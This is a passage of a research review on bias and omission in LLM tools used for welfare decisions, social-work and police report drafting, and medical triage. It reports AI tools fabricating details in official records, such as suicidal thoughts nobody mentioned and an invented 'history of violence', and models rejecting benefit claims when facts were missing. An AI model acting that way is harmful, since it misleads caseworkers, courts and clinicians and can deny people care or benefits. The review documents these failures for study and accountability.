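Huijzer and Chen (2025) compared LLMs' decisions with their summaries in *Discrimination by LLMs*, a project with UWV, the Dutch agency for employment and social security. They gave 70 requests, including applications for loans, visas and welfare, to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. Each text contained arguments for and against approval. They varied the applicant's age (25, 45 or 65), gender and background, and either stated the gender and background or implied them with a name.

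When the models had to answer yes or no, they generally favoured women, younger people and African Americans. The largest gap was 19.5 percentage points, between African-American and European-American applicants in GPT-4o's answers to Dutch prompts. That figure covers only the 10 requests for which the model's answer wasn't already nearly certain. Across all 70 requests and all conditions, the gaps averaged about 3 points for background, 2 for gender and 1.5 for age. GPT-3.5, however, was less likely to approve applicants when the prompt stated that they had a Turkish background.

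In the second test, the models summarised the same texts. Huijzer and Chen removed words that revealed the person's age, gender or background, then repeated the yes-or-no test on the summaries. If a model had left out the strongest argument for women more often than for men, approval should have become less likely for women. The researchers found almost no such differences. The one exception favoured 25-year-olds in GPT-3.5's English summaries, and with so many comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

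These results don't necessarily contradict Rickman's. The Dutch study's texts averaged 120 words, which leaves little to omit, while his contained at least 200. Huijzer and Chen looked for changed decisions, whereas Rickman counted words, and a change from "unable" to "requires assistance" may be too small to change a decision. The studies also used different models. The Dutch study offers limited evidence about benefits, because only one of its 70 requests was for welfare.

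Adding a summary may even make predictions more equal across groups. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou, 2026) used the records of 471 homeless people to test whether LLMs could predict the best housing each person would obtain. For a version of Llama 3 that the researchers had trained on past outcomes, the success rate for each racial or gender group differed from the overall rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points when the model had only standard details such as age and previous placements. The average difference fell to 2.1 points when the model also had summaries of outreach workers' notes, while accuracy hardly changed (70.2% without the summaries and 68.6% with them).

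One plausible reason is that the notes describe circumstances the standard details leave out. But the researchers tested the model on only about 70 people, and women made up roughly a fifth of the full dataset, so a few cases could account for much of the improvement. The gain also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt drew attention to the best housing a person had previously had, the largest gap for any group rose from 9.7 to 47 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that previous housing partly reflects unequal access in the past.

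### What social workers report

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Scribe and Prejudice*, a study of AI transcription in social work. It draws on interviews with 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on care law.

Many of the interviewees were enthusiastic. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes one who no longer worked at weekends and another who couldn't imagine doing the job without the tool. Some thought it recorded information they might otherwise have forgotten. This is an important advantage, because a tired social worker who writes up a visit from memory also leaves things out.

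Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, presented the findings in CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?* He said some social workers had halved the time they spent on documents, while others only occasionally saved two or three minutes. Several felt more present in conversations because they no longer had to take notes. At the same event, a manager from Dumfries and Galloway Council said staff in a pilot had saved up to nine hours a week on average.

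The tools also misrepresented people. One draft referred to suicidal thoughts that the person had never mentioned, and the social worker removed the reference before filing the note. Other errors reached official files, including wrong names and, in one child's file, irrelevant talk about a cat. Bruff also described records that mentioned the weather or somebody's pets when the social worker wanted them to show that a child's parents were arguing intensely. A later reader of such a record could miss that the child was distressed, even if every statement in it were true.

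Social workers disagreed about how much checking a draft needs. Some took two minutes to look for glaring errors, while CASCAIDr mentions hour-long checks. Some who checked every line saved no time.

A quick check is more likely to catch an invention, such as the false reference to suicidal thoughts, than an omission. But the person who checks a meeting note was at the meeting and may remember what is missing, whereas a colleague reading a summary of an old file can't.

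Managers' plans for the time saved by AI could make careful checking less likely. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. None of the interviewees thought errors remained in their own notes, but some had seen possible AI errors in colleagues' work. Interviews can't show how often errors remain in records, and councils' evaluations have mostly measured efficiency rather than the records' quality.

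Researchers at the University of York showed each of 1,127 carers one of three versions of a needs assessment, according to slides from CELCIS. The carers rated the process far lower if nobody checked the AI's summary. If someone did check it, they were more confident that the council had enough information for a fair decision than they were with handwritten notes, but they had more doubts about privacy. The description didn't say whether the check would take two minutes or an hour.

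### Who is poorly served

Newcastle City Council acknowledges that errors could lead to unfair outcomes, particularly for people with strong accents or atypical language. Its safeguards include staff checks and the supplier's reported accuracy of 98%. That average could hide much lower accuracy for some speakers. If the program got 99% of words right for most people but only 80% for the one speaker in 20 whose accent it handles badly, its average would still be about 98%. The LLM could then turn that speaker's garbled transcript into a fluent summary, which would make the errors harder to spot.

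Bruff said that academic research has found lower accuracy for people with some accents or speech impediments and for some who speak English as a second language. The institute's interviews didn't measure these differences. Social workers said they wouldn't use the tools with people who have paranoia or schizophrenia, and they worried about recording children who had bad experiences of police interviews. In Newcastle, social workers take handwritten notes for anyone who objects. People who aren't recorded avoid the tool's mistakes, but they may end up with less detailed records than everyone else.

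### Benefit decisions

Welfare agencies automated decisions long before LLMs existed. In 2015, for example, a Michigan system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of unemployment fraud (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, *Learning When Not to Decide*, 2026). Older systems typically apply fixed rules or calculate scores from data such as dates and earnings, whereas an LLM can also read a claimant's account or a hearing transcript. It can therefore use facts that don't fit on a form, but omissions and framing in those documents can also affect its answer.

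Nevada planned to use LLMs to help decide unemployment appeals. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* describes a Google system that would analyse transcripts of the appeals and recommend a decision to a human referee. Colorado has piloted AI tools for staff who decide claims, and New Hampshire is testing an assistant that collects more complete information at the start of a claim.

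Missing information is a central problem in these cases. Suppose a worker quits a week after her employer cuts her pay from $35 to $25 an hour. Under Colorado's rules, her claim depends partly on whether she objected to the cut. If this isn't in the file, the right response is to ask her.

Afane and colleagues wrote 250 questions about Colorado's rules and withheld essential facts from 56% of them. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Google's NotebookLM, all of which had the relevant law and official guidance. With complete information, the systems were right 84% to 90% of the time. When facts were missing, they recognised only 15% of the time, on average, that they couldn't decide.

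Claude Sonnet 4.5 declared the claimant ineligible in 68% of the incomplete cases, although none contained a disqualifying fact. Explicit instructions to look for missing facts helped, but they also made GPT-5.2 too cautious, and its accuracy on complete cases fell from 85% to 68%. A procedure that first listed the required facts and then checked each one reached 89% accuracy on both complete and incomplete cases. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

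The results suggest that if a summary leaves out the worker's objection to the pay cut, a second model may not notice the gap and may reject her claim. Afane and colleagues didn't test summaries or compare claimants by gender, race or language. But they note that claimants may not know which facts matter legally, and people who have had no help with their claim are probably the most likely to leave them out.

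LLMs can also help people claim benefits they are entitled to. Nava PBC, a company that builds public services, estimates that more than $228 billion in benefits goes unclaimed in the United States each year. It developed a chatbot that explains programme rules to caseworkers in plain language. In a randomised trial, the chatbot improved caseworkers' accuracy by 40% on average, with the largest gains in the most difficult cases, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. In a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, caseworkers tended to use it less over time.

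Another approach keeps the LLM out of the eligibility decision. *PeerCoPilot* (2025) describes an assistant for organisations that support people with mental-health problems. GPT-4 extracts details such as age, income and savings from what the user enters, and fixed formulas then estimate which benefits the person could get. This avoids relying on the model's knowledge of the rules, which may be wrong or out of date. But if GPT-4 misses a sentence explaining that a man's savings have run out, the estimate will use the wrong amount even though the formula is correct.

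## Healthcare

Hospitals and patients use LLMs mainly to help with triage, suggest tests or treatment, write medical notes, and answer patients' questions. In triage, which means deciding how urgently each patient needs care, a detail unrelated to the illness may change the model's output. A note generated from a recorded consultation may omit a symptom that later staff need to know about. When a patient asks for advice, their message is often the model's only evidence, so the way they write can affect the answer.

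### The same emergency with different labels

In April 2025, Nature Medicine published a study by Mahmud Omar and colleagues that tested nine LLMs on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers presented each case with 32 patient backgrounds and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. They changed labels such as race, income, housing and sexuality but kept the clinical details the same.

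The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients labelled as high-income, and more often advised no further testing for those labelled as low-income. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ for urgent care, invasive procedures and mental-health assessments. The largest reported difference was in mental-health assessments. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, states that the models recommended them about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ groups than for others.

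More care isn't always better, because an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks and a psychiatric assessment for someone with chest pain can suggest that the problem is in their mind. The labels may also have made the differences larger than they would be in practice. Doctors seldom write "heterosexual" or "high-income" in an emergency file, so a model may treat such a label as relevant simply because it was included, as probably happened when mortgage prompts stated a neighbourhood's minority share.

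### When a difference is medically justified

According to the same review, no clinical reasoning or guideline supported the differences that Omar and colleagues found. But a difference between groups is justified if group membership changes the probability of a disease or the effect of a treatment, and the patient's file contains no better measure of either. For example, sickle cell disease is much more common among people of African descent, so a patient's ancestry can be a reason to test for it, but ancestry adds nothing to the diagnosis once the test result is in the file.

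A patient's income doesn't change what a scan can reveal. It may affect whether they can pay, but that is something to discuss with them, not a reason to call the scan unnecessary. Homelessness is a harder case, because someone with pneumonia who has nowhere warm to recover may need a hospital bed when another patient could go home. Homelessness can therefore justify a different discharge plan, but not a psychiatric assessment for someone who came in with a broken wrist.

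A model can also do harm by ignoring a difference that matters. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* (Cho, 2026) describes how software that learns mainly from men's data treats men's patterns as normal. Heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, ordinarily falls in the second half of the menstrual cycle, and a program that doesn't account for this may mistake the fall for anxiety. In one small study, a program that assessed mental health from phone data was right for 87% of men and 71% of women. Rebalancing the data reduced the gap from about 16 percentage points to less than 2. That program wasn't an LLM, but LLMs learn from medical writing that has long focused on men.

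Researchers can test what kinds of patients an LLM imagines by default by asking it to write cases for medical students. In a 2024 study, Zack and colleagues found that GPT-4's patients were stereotyped and didn't match the actual distribution of diseases. According to the summary in *Fairness in AI-Driven Oncology*, the model overestimated how common prostate cancer, high blood pressure, HIV and sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) are among Black patients, but its figures for colon cancer were close to the real ones. A student who learns from such cases may be slow to recognise sarcoidosis in a White patient.

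*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that, among three Chinese models, Baichuan was more likely than Qwen or Ernie to under-represent ethnic minorities in teaching cases. It also reports that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication.

### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors can't easily measure how well the kidneys filter blood, so they estimate it from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. The result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces the use of race in this calculation to a 1999 equation, whose developers justified it by claiming that Black people have more muscle on average. In the 2009 version, for two people with the same age, sex and creatinine level:

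```
estimate for a Black patient  =  estimate for a non-Black patient × 1.159
```

A higher eGFR means healthier kidneys. In the United States, patients can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their eGFR is 20 or below. If a formula that adjusts for race gives a White patient 18, it gives a Black patient with the same blood test 20.9, which is too high to qualify. A 2021 consensus statement recommended equations without race (Mensah, 2026, *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*).

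*Large language models propagate race-based medicine* (Omiye, Lester and colleagues, 2023) put nine questions to ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, five times each. When asked "How do I calculate eGFR?" (an estimate of kidney function), both OpenAI models sometimes told the user to adjust for race, although the question didn't mention it. Some answers justified the adjustment with false claims about muscle mass. These answers frame race as an ordinary step in the calculation, and they are also biased by omission if they don't mention that medical societies had abandoned that step two years earlier.

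For lung capacity, the models gave race-based answers only when the question mentioned a Black patient. In all five runs, GPT-4 correctly rejected the idea that Black and White patients have different pain thresholds. Many errors appeared in only some of the five answers to a question, so running each question only once could have missed some of them.

A model can also apply the adjustment without stating it. *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three models for the eGFR of 20,000 simulated patients and calculated how much race changed their estimates. GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients, almost exactly the 2009 adjustment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 22.7% higher and Gemini 1.5 Pro's were 0.8% higher. Newer models have replaced all three, but the method would work on any model and doesn't depend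 on the model's description of its own reasoning.

The old race adjustment had some basis in biology. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene* links genetic variants more common in people of African ancestry to higher creatinine. But race is a poor proxy for those variants, and the paper argues for using a person's own genes instead. Removing race doesn't make the estimates accurate for everyone. *Performance of estimated glomerular filtration rate equations across ethnic groups* compared five equations with direct measurements in 15,879 people in the UK. All five overestimated kidney function on average, and they were least accurate for South Asians, whom the 1999 equation had grouped with everyone else who was not African American. An answer that gives a single precise number omits this uncertainty.

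### Newer tests of triage and pain treatment

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on 9,346 counterfactual pairs based on emergency records from a Boston hospital. The two records in each pair differed in the patient's gender and first name. The models rated urgency from 1 (needs resuscitation) to 5 (not urgent). Swapping the gender and name changed the rating in 9.9% of pairs for GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.8% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, with the other three models in between.

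A high rate of changes doesn't necessarily mean that one gender does worse. In 100 pairs, Nemotron would rate the woman as less urgent about 21 times and the man about 23 times. Gemini 3 Flash changed its rating in only 11.7% of pairs, but women got the less urgent rating 1.34 times as often as men. The ratio was 2.15 for DeepSeek-V3.1 and close to even for the other two models. A hospital that chose the model with the fewest changes might not get the one that treated women most fairly, and a hospital that checked only the average gap could end up with Nemotron, whose ratings were the least consistent.

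Tests of pain treatment have found less bias. In US emergency departments, White patients have been more likely than others to receive opioids, which are strong painkillers. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether 17 models reproduce this pattern. They varied the patient's race and sex, either stated or implied by a name, and collected 58,080 responses in November 2026. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the 50 cases that clinicians had written, no difference in pain ratings exceeded 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Six differences were significant when the researchers considered each model separately, and all six favoured Black patients.

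The result for opioids is less certain. Most differences in the clinician-written cases were clearly smaller than 10 percentage points, but a small gap could still exist. The choice of model affected the recommendation far more than the patient's race did. For a White man, a version of Gemma 3 recommended the high dose in 6% of answers, while Llama 3.2 recommended it in 93%, the lowest and highest rates among the models. The same Gemma model recommended it about 25 percentage points more often when an online provider ran it at full precision than when the researchers ran a compressed copy on their own computer.

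Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker. If the researchers had used only that name for White men, they might have wrongly reported a bias in favour of every other group.

The models had to give short answers in a fixed format, and the researchers didn't analyse the one-sentence explanations. A model could therefore recommend the same drug for two patients but describe one as "in severe pain" and the other as "reporting severe pain", and this audit would not detect the difference.

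Vohra and Ravikiran's name-based test, which covered triage and lending, also found no significant differences. Young and Matthews describe another triage audit in which homelessness, substance use and a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Recent evidence of racial bias in these tasks is therefore weak. The evidence for an effect of homelessness is stronger because Omar and colleagues also found one. Gender bias in triage depends heavily on the model.

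### Pain that staff don't write down

In a pilot for the pain audit, the case descriptions included the patient's own pain score, and four models repeated that score in 61% to 100% of their answers. A model will probably treat the pain as severe if a nurse records "9 out of 10", but it has to infer the severity from other details if nobody records a score.

*Gender and ethnicity bias in medicine* (Markowitz, 2022) analysed 1.8 million notes about critical-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2001 to 2012. The word "pain" appeared in 22.7% of notes about White patients, 19.8% of those about Black patients and 14.7% of those about Asian patients. Markowitz concludes that physicians focused less on the pain of Black and Asian patients, but nurses and other staff also wrote many of the notes.

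These percentages aren't adjusted for diagnosis, so they don't measure how much pain went unrecorded. Some patients may have been in less pain, or unable to describe it in English. A second analysis adjusted for diagnosis, author and repeated visits, and counted words for negative emotions, including "pain". These made up 1.42% of the words in notes about White patients, 1.39% for Black patients and 1.36% for Asian patients. The differences are in the same direction but very small.

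An LLM can pass on such a gap without adding any bias. Suppose two patients report the same pain, but a nurse writes it down for only one of them. Faithful summaries of their notes will mention pain for only that patient. Neither summary is biased under Steen and Markert's preferred standard, which compares a summary with its source. Testing with a counterfactual pair wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both versions of the note leave out the pain. Finding the omission requires evidence from outside the file, such as the patient's account or a recording of the conversation.

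### Notes written from consultations

Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note, often called an ambient scribe, could reduce this kind of omission because it records what the patient says even if the doctor wouldn't have written it down. But like the transcription tools that social workers use, it can introduce errors. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains that if the software mixes up the speakers, a doctor's question can be transcribed as the patient's statement. "Any chest pain?" could then become a symptom the patient never reported.

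Speech recognition is particularly likely to miss short answers. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* cites a finding that it failed on more than 94% of brief "yes/no" cues, and an evaluation in which the software got about 7.4% of words wrong, compared with 0.4% for professional transcribers. These errors may affect some patients more than others. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* refers to an older study in which speech-recognition error rates were twice as high for Black speakers. It also mentions AI notes that left out symptoms important for safety.

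*Ambient scribe in general practice*, a study of family doctors, found no differences in the AI scribe's notes by patients' age, background or education. But summaries were worse when patients switched between languages during the visit. The scribe's notes were generally longer than the doctors' own but recorded fewer symptoms. They also missed findings from physical examinations because doctors hadn't said them aloud. For example, a doctor who finds that a patient's abdomen is tender has to say so or type it in later.

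*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that one tool's notes were about as good as those of human scribes across 710 visits. At another hospital, doctors used such a tool in only 11.2% of 8,740 visits. If they avoid it in visits they expect to be difficult, such as those that need an interpreter, evaluations of the finished notes will overstate its reliability. *Beyond Time Saved* points out that most published evaluations have involved mainly English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. Researchers could fill part of this gap by having actors perform the same consultation in different accents and languages, then checking which symptoms appear in the notes.

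### How a patient's writing changes the advice

Patients differ in how they write to chatbots and clinic message services. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether this affects the advice they get. They changed 61 messages from invented cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit in nine ways, without altering the medical facts. Some changes affected gender markers, some affected tone, and others affected only spelling, spacing or capital letters. Four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, then advised whether the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or have a lab test or something similar.

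The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the models switched to recommending care at home when the researchers changed a message than when they reran the original. For some of the messages, the researchers used doctors' answers to identify which switches were mistakes.

| Change to the message | Switches to care at home | Mistaken switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colourful or dramatic language | 6.5 | 5.9 |
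| All lower-case letters | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Gender swapped | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Extra spaces | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Uncertain language | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 1.0 (could be chance) | 1.8 |

MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* gives a larger figure, a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home. In the paper, that range includes changes both toward and away from this advice.

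Language models can treat tidy, unemotional standard English as the default, and patients who write differently can miss out on an appointment as a result. One study used extra spaces and typing errors to represent people with limited English or little experience with computers, and uncertain language to represent people with health anxiety. After most of the changes, the models wrongly advised women against seeing a clinician more often than they did men. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all gender markers and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

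The evidence has some weaknesses. The same small LLM rewrote the messages for tone and gender and classified the advice. The dramatic versions were also longer. A patient who jokes about a symptom might seem less ill to a doctor too, but Marzyeh Ghassemi, the study's senior author, told MIT News that the same kinds of changes did not affect clinicians in follow-up work. Gourabathina and colleagues claim only that the advice is unstable, not that a particular style always leads to less care. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may be less sensitive.

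The format of a test can also make a chatbot look worse than it is in use. A study in Nature Medicine reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (*Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, 2026) object that the test made the model answer with one of four letters and prevented it from asking questions. They tested five other models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and attribute the failures mainly to the test's format.

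A model's ability to ask questions matters most for patients whose first message leaves something out. Someone with limited English might write only "chest bad since morning". A model that must answer at once has to guess how serious this is, while one that can ask questions can find out whether the pain spreads to the arm or jaw.

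## Policing and immigration

A police report can help put someone in jail, and the record of an asylum interview can affect whether someone may stay in a country. An official writes each account, and the person it describes often can't read or correct it before others act on it. Ferguson (2025) points out in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that a police report is often the only official record of an incident, and that it affects pretrial detention, plea bargains and trials. Some US police departments now use LLMs to draft these reports, and the UK government uses one to summarise asylum interviews.

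### From body-camera audio to a report

The best-known product is Draft One, from Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras. Officers used it for about 100,000 reports in its first year, by Axon's count in Proof News' *Can AI Replace Cops' Work?* According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), the process has five steps:

1. When the officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and a program transcribes it.
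2. The officer chooses which recordings to use and enters the type of incident, the severity of the charge and whether there was an arrest.
3. The program suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate notes.
4. An LLM turns the transcript and notes into a draft of roughly 200 to 800 words, with bracketed gaps where information is missing.
5. The officer fills the gaps, edits the draft and signs a statement that it is accurate.

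A police report drafted from a transcript can't include anything that nobody said aloud, unless the officer adds it. The transcript doesn't record that a man nodded, had his hands raised or was bleeding. If an officer shouts "stop resisting" at someone who is lying still, the transcript includes the shout but not the fact that the person was still, so a draft that mentions resistance would match the transcript.

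Axon advises officers to describe events aloud as they happen and to repeat what people tell them, because the camera picks up its wearer's voice best. This fills some gaps in the recording, but it also adds more of the officer's interpretation. If a suspect exercises the right to remain silent, the recording won't include an account from them.

As of May 2026, Draft One worked only in English. Axon tells officers who speak another language to translate aloud, and the draft then uses their translation. KQED describes an officer in East Palo Alto, California, who interviewed a crying 14-year-old girl in Spanish and had Draft One to help with the report. In a case like this, the model receives the girl's account only through the officer's English translation.

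The City of Boulder in Colorado warns that drafts can be worse when several people talk at once, when someone speaks an unsupported language, and for long interviews, chaotic incidents and serious crimes. By default, Draft One doesn't write drafts about felonies or arrests, but a department can change this setting.

Departments can also choose safeguards to make officers read the drafts. One adds absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels, which the officer has to delete before submitting the report. Another requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words. An officer who deletes the absurd sentences has probably read the draft, but may still not notice that it leaves out a fact, such as that the suspect's hands were raised.

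Recording everything people say has advantages too. The COPS Office, part of the US Justice Department, reports that supporters value a record of speech the officer didn't notice or has forgotten. A bystander's remark that clears a suspect could get into the report this way.

### Statements from victims of domestic abuse

A pilot scheme by police in Hertfordshire, England, shows what can go wrong when a recording is turned into a written account. The force tested a tool called ADA, which wrote witness statements from video calls with victims of domestic abuse. *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement* (Walley and Glasspoole-Bird, 2025) is based on interviews with staff and a comparison of 14 AI statements with eight that officers had written.

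ADA missed injuries unless someone mentioned them, so one officer made a point of saying "I can see you've got a bruise" during the call. ADA also couldn't detect that a witness was upset. Officers could add such details afterwards if they remembered them.

The officer and ADA each wrote a statement from the same interview. The officer gave the exact dates of the incidents, while ADA wrote "on a Sunday morning". Both statements describe a man stopping the witness's call to the emergency services, but the officer wrote that he "knocked the phone out of my hand", while ADA wrote that he took the phone and disconnected the call.

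ADA also invented details. One early statement described a man with "a known history of violence, although he has never been violent towards me". The witness had said neither of these things. The second half could have badly damaged a case against him if nobody had caught it.

A witness statement is supposed to use the witness's own words, but ADA often replaced them with formal ones. One officer noticed the word "insidious", which the witness hadn't used. Officers worried that a court might doubt witnesses who spoke differently from their statements. The developers fixed several early errors and were preparing a new version by the end of the evaluation, so these examples don't show how well the tool works now.

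### Trials of time and accuracy

Police departments buy these tools mainly to save time. Axon has advertised that a police department in Fort Collins, Colorado, cut the time it spent on reports by 82%. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested Draft One by randomly assigning 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use it or to write reports as usual.

Across 755 reports, Draft One made no significant difference to the time between opening a report and submitting it. A few reports took extremely long, so the researchers also analysed the times on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of such cases. That analysis gave an estimated saving of about 2%, with a margin of error from roughly 20% less time to 20% more. The trial therefore can't rule out a modest saving, but 82% is far outside its range. One likely reason for the lack of a clear saving is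 that officers still have to enter data about every person and piece of property themselves.

Officers' impressions were more favourable. In a follow-up study, *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) found that 48% of those who had used the tool thought it saved them time. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, dropped Draft One after a three-month trial because reviewing the drafts used up much of the time saved, according to the digital-rights group EFF. In Hertfordshire, ADA added an estimated 18.5 minutes per incident, although one officer with dyslexia reported saving a lot of time.

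As in social work, staff may have less time to check drafts if managers expect time savings and assign more cases. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird raise this concern about officers having to produce statements quickly and move on.

Adams and others asked 92 experienced police supervisors to rate the quality of 80 reports from a randomised trial, without telling them which ones involved AI. The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy. According to a summary by the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, the ratings fell from roughly the 50th to the 36th percentile. They measure how accurate the reports seemed, not how many factual errors they contained.

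The accuracy result may also be due to chance. Supervisors rated six qualities, and if the six were independent, a result this strong on at least one of them would occur by chance about one time in five. All six ratings were lower for the AI-assisted reports, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the overall quality scores did not differ reliably.

The supervisors approved about 22% of reports in both groups, even though they rated the AI-assisted ones as less complete. They couldn't tell which reports involved AI. A supervisor's approval therefore offers little protection against omissions, as does a review by an assessor who reads only a summary of someone's care notes.

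Axon's own research is more favourable. In its *Draft One Double Blind Study*, 24 outside experts compared Draft One narratives with officers' narratives, again without knowing which was which. According to Adams and colleagues, Axon found that Draft One's narratives had better terminology and coherence and were about as complete and neutral as the officers'. Fair and Just Prosecution warned prosecutors about the lack of independent evaluations in *AI Generated Police Reports* (June 2025). The supervisors' ratings partly fill that gap, but they concern the tool as it was in 2024.

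### Whether to keep the first draft

Suppose an officer testifies that a suspect "pulled away", repeating a phrase from a report drafted with AI. The defence may want to know whether the officer remembers this or first read it in the AI's draft. Comparing the draft with the final report would show which words the officer added or changed. The video could show whether the suspect pulled away, but not who first described it that way.

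Axon originally chose not to store the AI drafts of police reports. EFF reported in 2025 that an Axon employee presented this as an advantage, since departments wouldn't have "extra copies floating around". Another employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every version either. EFF rejects the comparison because an AI draft, unlike an earlier version of a typed report, contains text that the officer didn't write. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, have refused to accept AI-written narratives.

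Two states regulate these reports directly. Utah was the first to require disclosure and California the second, according to Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice*. The table compares the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) with California's *Penal Code section 13663*:

| Requirement | Utah, from 7 May 2025 | California, from 1 January 2026 |
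| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of AI use | A disclaimer in the report | A set statement, plus the name of every AI program used |
| Officer's duty | Certify that they have read and reviewed the report for accuracy | Sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and the facts are true |
| First draft | No duty to keep it | Keep it as long as the final report |
| Record of use | None required | Who used the AI, and any footage it used |

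Utah's law covers other law enforcement records as well as reports. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) advises departments in other states to prepare for similar rules by using California's requirements.

Axon has since added an option to keep the original drafts, but leaves it off by default. Even when it's on, the system doesn't save the notes that the officer typed or dictated before the draft. If a draft includes a claim that isn't in the recording, a lawyer may be unable to tell whether it came from the officer or the model.

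Hertfordshire police expected that they would have to keep and disclose more documents. When a case goes to court, the officer has to disclose the first transcript and any amended version, so that both sides can see the changes. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird say this adds work, with at least three more documents per case, but it gives the defence a way to trace an error.

### Group differences and dialect

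None of these studies tested whether AI-written reports describe some groups less fairly than others. The Manchester trial measured only time. The Hertfordshire evaluation compared AI statements with human ones but didn't compare statements from different groups, so it didn't test one user's view that ADA was "completely neutral" towards most protected groups. Axon's experts rated neutrality, but a report can seem neutral on its own and still be harsher than the one the model would have written about somebody else. Neither Utah's law nor California's requires departments to check for such differences.

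A department could check the program for bias by giving it two transcripts that differ only in a name or a dialect. Research on dialect prejudice suggests that comparing dialects would be worthwhile.

In a 2024 study that Resnik cites, Hofmann and others gave models the same content in African American English and Standard American English without mentioning race. The models assigned less prestigious jobs to the speakers of African American English.

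In another test, the models judged imaginary defendants using only a short text by each one, which contained no evidence about the crime. They convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used Standard American English. When choosing between life in prison and death for first-degree murder, they chose death for 27.7% and 22.8%, respectively.

Unlike a real court, the models had no evidence to weigh and little to go on except the wording, so the test probably exaggerates the effect dialect would have on a decision based on a full case file. It still shows that dialect can act as a proxy for race. The models ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and newer ones have since replaced them all.

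*Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Bui and others in which models associated speakers of German dialects with being uneducated or careless. These associations also affected the models' choices in simulated hiring, and they were stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples. In Hofmann's study, by contrast, models were positive about African Americans when asked directly. Developers may have trained models to be careful about race but not about regional German speech.

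Oldenhof and colleagues studied Straattaal, a Dutch urban way of speaking that borrows words from the languages of several migrant communities, such as "doekoe" (money) from the Surinamese language Sranan. They gave 83 Dutch speakers a reaction-time test of how strongly they linked such words with people from a migration background, and gave LLMs a similar word-matching task. Both people and models made the link, and it was stronger in larger and newer models.

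Straattaal developed in migrant communities, so linking it with migrants isn't necessarily prejudice. The harm would come from using that link to judge someone, and the study's main tests measured associations rather than decisions. But a model given a police transcript containing "doekoe" could infer something about the speaker's background even if nobody mentions it.

Rewriting every statement in standard language would hide the speaker's dialect from later readers, including other programs. But the dialect could still affect the first model's output, and the rewriting would replace the witness's own words, as ADA did. It is safer to quote important statements exactly and keep the recording with the report.

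### Asylum interview summaries

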